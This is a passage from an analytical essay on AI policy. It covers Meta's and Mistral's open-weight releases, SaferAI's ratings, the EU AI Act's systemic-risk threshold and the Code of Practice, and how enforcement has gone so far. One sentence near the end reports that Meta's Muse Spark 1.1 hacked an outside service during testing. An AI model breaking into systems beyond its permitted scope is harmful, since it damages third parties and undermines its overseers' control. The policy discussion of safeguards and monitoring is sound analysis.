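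Mistral has a better case about the benefits of openness, for which SaferAI gives almost no credit. One criterion covers letting outsiders repeat a company's tests, and another covers promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings. Full marks on both would add about 0.9 points to a company's score. All twelve companies got 0% on the second, although anyone who downloads Meta's weights can test the model and publish the results without Meta's permission. Tests by people who download the weights come too late to affect the decision to release them.

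In other respects SaferAI's method may be too lenient on open releases. A company gets the same credit for describing its refusal training whether it keeps the model on a server or publishes weights from which users can remove the refusals. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta promises to stress-test its safeguards only for models it is not considering for external release. They come closest to addressing the problem in a criterion on matching the efforts of real attackers, where they suggest testing a model retrained for a dangerous task, in case someone obtains the weights. The criterion is worth 1.5 points out of 100 for open and closed models alike, even though attackers would have to steal a closed model's weights and are certain to have an open model's.

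## Meta, Mistral and the European rules for general-purpose models

Unlike SaferAI's ratings, the EU's AI Act is legally binding. In 2023, while governments were still negotiating the text, Mistral lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of it.

### The 2023 dispute over the AI Act

The disputed rules concerned "foundation models", the general-purpose models on which companies build chatbots and other products. Arthur Mensch had compared models to a programming language that October, and in November he based a legal argument on the comparison. "We don't regulate the C language because one can use it to develop malware," he wrote in a statement that Willison reproduced. Governments ban malware and strengthen networks instead, and Mensch wanted them to regulate the uses of language models in the same way. In May 2024 he told TIME that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models: "I only see benefits."

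Campos published his essay on risk management the same autumn. He wasn't answering Mensch, but they disagreed about who should act and when. If the law covers only uses, Mistral has no duties until someone builds something with its model. Campos wanted the developer to assess the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level before then.

The comparison with C becomes less convincing as models improve. A C compiler only translates a program that somebody has already worked out how to write, whereas a capable model can work that out for people who couldn't do it alone. Mensch was right that a developer can't foresee every product. The Act deals with this by regulating risky uses as well as models.

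Mistral made its case largely through the French government. It opened a Brussels office in the summer of 2023 and put Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, in charge of EU relations. O played a key role in getting France to oppose rules for foundation models, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. The start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied the German government, and Italy joined France and Germany in opposing the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against business influence on EU policy, wrote that the three countries' opposition "proved largely successful" in the final negotiations that December. The Act still regulates the models themselves, however, which Mensch had not wanted.

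Mistral had presented itself as a European alternative to the American companies. Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, reported that it was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while lobbying on the Act. The overlap gave critics a reason to suspect that Microsoft had a part in the lobbying, but it doesn't show that Microsoft did. Campos does not appear to have commented publicly on Mistral's campaign.

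### Where the exemption for open models ends

The Act partly exempts some open-weight models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and for companies that build on the model. Constantin explains that this duty does not apply to a free and open-source model if its weights, architecture and usage information are public and its licence neither forbids commercial use nor limits the number of users. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

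Many downloadable models don't meet these conditions. A rule like Llama 2's for firms with more than 700 million monthly users would disqualify a model today. Meta's small Glimmer model, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, probably qualifies, but Muse Spark Open may not, because of its commercial terms.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and keep them secure, according to a European Parliament briefing, EPRS (2025). These duties apply whether or not the model has an open licence.

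A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), so its training compute was about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. Mistral 7B would have needed about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, fifteen times as many as Llama was trained on. The strictest duties therefore don't apply to the kind of small model for which Mensch's argument made most sense.

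It is harder to tell whether the newest open models cross the threshold. When a model uses only some of its weights at a time, the formula counts only those active weights. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion of them and would cross the threshold if trained on about 40 trillion tokens. Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 processors for about two months, which comes to 10^25 operations if each processor averaged roughly 5 × 10^14 a second. That rate is slightly higher than Meta got from each Nvidia H100 chip when training Llama 3.1, but newer chips are faster, so Large 4 may well be above the threshold. These are only estimates, but they suggest that a model with a trillion weights can be close to the threshold.

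Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, observes that Meta's current policy of opening weaker models and withholding the best ones matches the split in the exemption. This may be a coincidence, since Alexandr Wang cited safety and capabilities as the reasons for the policy, and the exemption saves a company only some paperwork.

### Campos on the Code of Practice

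The Code of Practice explains in more detail how a developer can meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* counts Meta's Llama among these models.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, an August 2025 talk at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Campos (2025) called the Code "a major success". Nine independent experts led the drafting over ten months, and developers gave their views in more than ten workshops. He liked that the Code generally sets goals and lets companies choose how to reach them. Every company covered by the safety chapter has to consider four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. He complained that companies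 had previously chosen for themselves which risks to consider.

He was especially pleased that developers would have to estimate the size of their risks. A company might say that, with its planned protections, the chance of someone misusing the model to kill more than a thousand people was between 1% and 10%. In 2023 he had criticised Anthropic for writing "unlikely" without a number, and the requirement partly addressed that criticism. An interval that wide is still a poor basis for a decision. He expected that governments would see the estimates but the public probably would not. He thought companies kept such figures private because publishing them would be bad public relations.

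He also praised the duty to protect model weights from theft by non-state actors, including a company's own employees. He called this "a very big deal" and doubted that companies would be ready by mid-2026. Anthropic had recently removed protection against insiders from its security standard, ten days before releasing a new model. Campos suspected that the company had found this protection harder to achieve than it expected.

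Campos said that companies almost never publicly described the disasters they were worried about, "except Meta actually". He thought even a ten-line scenario would help, because without one nobody outside the company can tell what a risk threshold is based on. SaferAI also rated Meta highly for risk modelling.

Campos did not discuss open weights as a category or mention Mistral in the talk. He noted that the Code's chairs had suggested raising the threshold to 10^26 operations, which would substantially reduce the number of models the AI Office has to deal with. The higher threshold would also remove Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption of systemic risk, though he did not mention this.

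### Security and monitoring once weights are public

The Code requires developers to protect a model's weights against theft until they make the weights available for download or securely delete them. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. Campos praised the requirement without mentioning these limits.

It makes sense to end the duty when a model is published, since anyone can then download it. The exemption for weaker models is more debatable. It follows the marginal-risk reasoning that SaferAI has criticised in companies' frameworks, because each stronger open model exempts more closed ones. But a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than one they can download.

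A developer that publishes a model's weights must still follow the rest of the safety chapter. It must assess the risks and decide whether they are acceptable. Its safeguards must also withstand attacks such as retraining, and how strong they need to be depends partly on how it releases the model. For a model that could cause serious harm, these requirements are close to what Campos's 2023 criteria imply for an open release.

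Monitoring is much harder for an open model. Campos's main example was a company checking its API for customers who are building weapons. He also said a company would have two days to report that someone had used its API to break into a country's critical infrastructure. A developer can't reliably do either for copies that people run on their own machines. It can still take reports from outsiders, another kind of monitoring Campos listed, but he was sceptical about how companies handle them. He recalled that after companies set up reporting addresses under White House commitments in 2023, someone tested them and found that almost none of the reported flaws were fixed.

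### Meta's refusal and Mistral's signature

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the scope of the Act (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He also warned that it could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies (The Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*). Meta could have signed only some of the chapters, but it rejected all of them (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025).

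Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, while the Code also describes how they should organise themselves to do so. Campos said the internal governance section surprised him most, because it was the biggest change from existing practice. Companies must make an executive responsible for each risk, set up a committee that oversees only risk, and have internal auditors check the process. SaferAI had given Meta 0% for both internal audit and a board risk committee, so signing would have required real changes in both areas. It is unknown whether this influenced Meta's decision.

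The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because refusing to sign doesn't release Meta from the Act. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* explains that a company that stays out has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Meta can choose its own method, but it no longer has the standard way of showing that the method is good enough.

Mistral signed, though it voiced concerns. Mensch had softened his opposition in March 2025, when he told Bertuzzi (2025) that the Act was premature and too focused on technology but "in a workable state". That summer Mistral nevertheless joined Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and others in asking for a two-year pause, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* reported. The Commission declined. Mensch still argues that "regulation favours the big players", because large American companies can absorb the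 cost more easily than European start-ups (Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*). Unlike his 2023 objection, this one concerns the cost of complying and would hold even if models were dangerous enough to regulate.

Mistral's signature commits it to a written safety framework for any model with systemic risk. Mistral had not published one when SaferAI issued its ratings in December 2025, but that alone doesn't put it in breach. The duty applies only if its models cross the systemic-risk threshold, and a company can send its framework to the AI Office without publishing it in full.

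### Enforcement and Campos's predictions

When a listener asked whether any company had not signed, Campos named Meta and predicted that it would look for convenient readings of the law. He said Meta had already added a notice to a model's download page telling people not to deploy the model in the EU. He expected the AI Office to reject the notice as a means of compliance.

Campos may have been too confident in dismissing the idea. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product for the EU market can count as the provider and take on the duties if the model's developer has clearly excluded that market. However, a notice beside a download button may not exclude it clearly enough, and it doesn't stop someone in Europe from downloading the file.

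Campos also predicted that Meta might face a fine of 3% or 4% of global revenue within a year to eighteen months, between August 2026 and February 2027. The 4% figure was wrong, since the Act caps such fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion would be roughly $4.9 billion. Campos added that the AI Office would prefer to avoid a fine, would escalate gradually and would probably end up in court.

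The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies, even for merely refusing to provide information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office expected companies to have signed the Code by then or to be complying in another way.

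The European Commission asked AI developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, would not name the companies that received these safety questions. Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when a reporter asked whether they were among them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A developer that publishes weights can describe protections against theft only for the models whose weights it keeps private, and it can say little about how it monitors use of the others.

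By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, but it appears to have taken no public action against Meta (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). So the best-known enforcement has involved two signatories that keep their leading models closed. Their incidents had made international headlines. Constantin reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had also hacked an outside service during testing, though that breach and others came through one testing supplier that had left its systems exposed.

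A fine by February 2027 looks unlikely. In October the Commission's procedural rules for fines were still a draft. Under that draft, investigative steps could restart a five-year limitation period, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Commission therefore has plenty of time, and Campos's general expectation of slow escalation has held up better than the date he gave.

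He also expected the Code to improve the most careful companies more than the least careful ones, which would "play hardball" and do the minimum. He doubted that Europe could make those companies manage risk properly without help from other large countries. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). With so few staff, the office will find it hard to check a company like Meta that has chosen its own way to comply.
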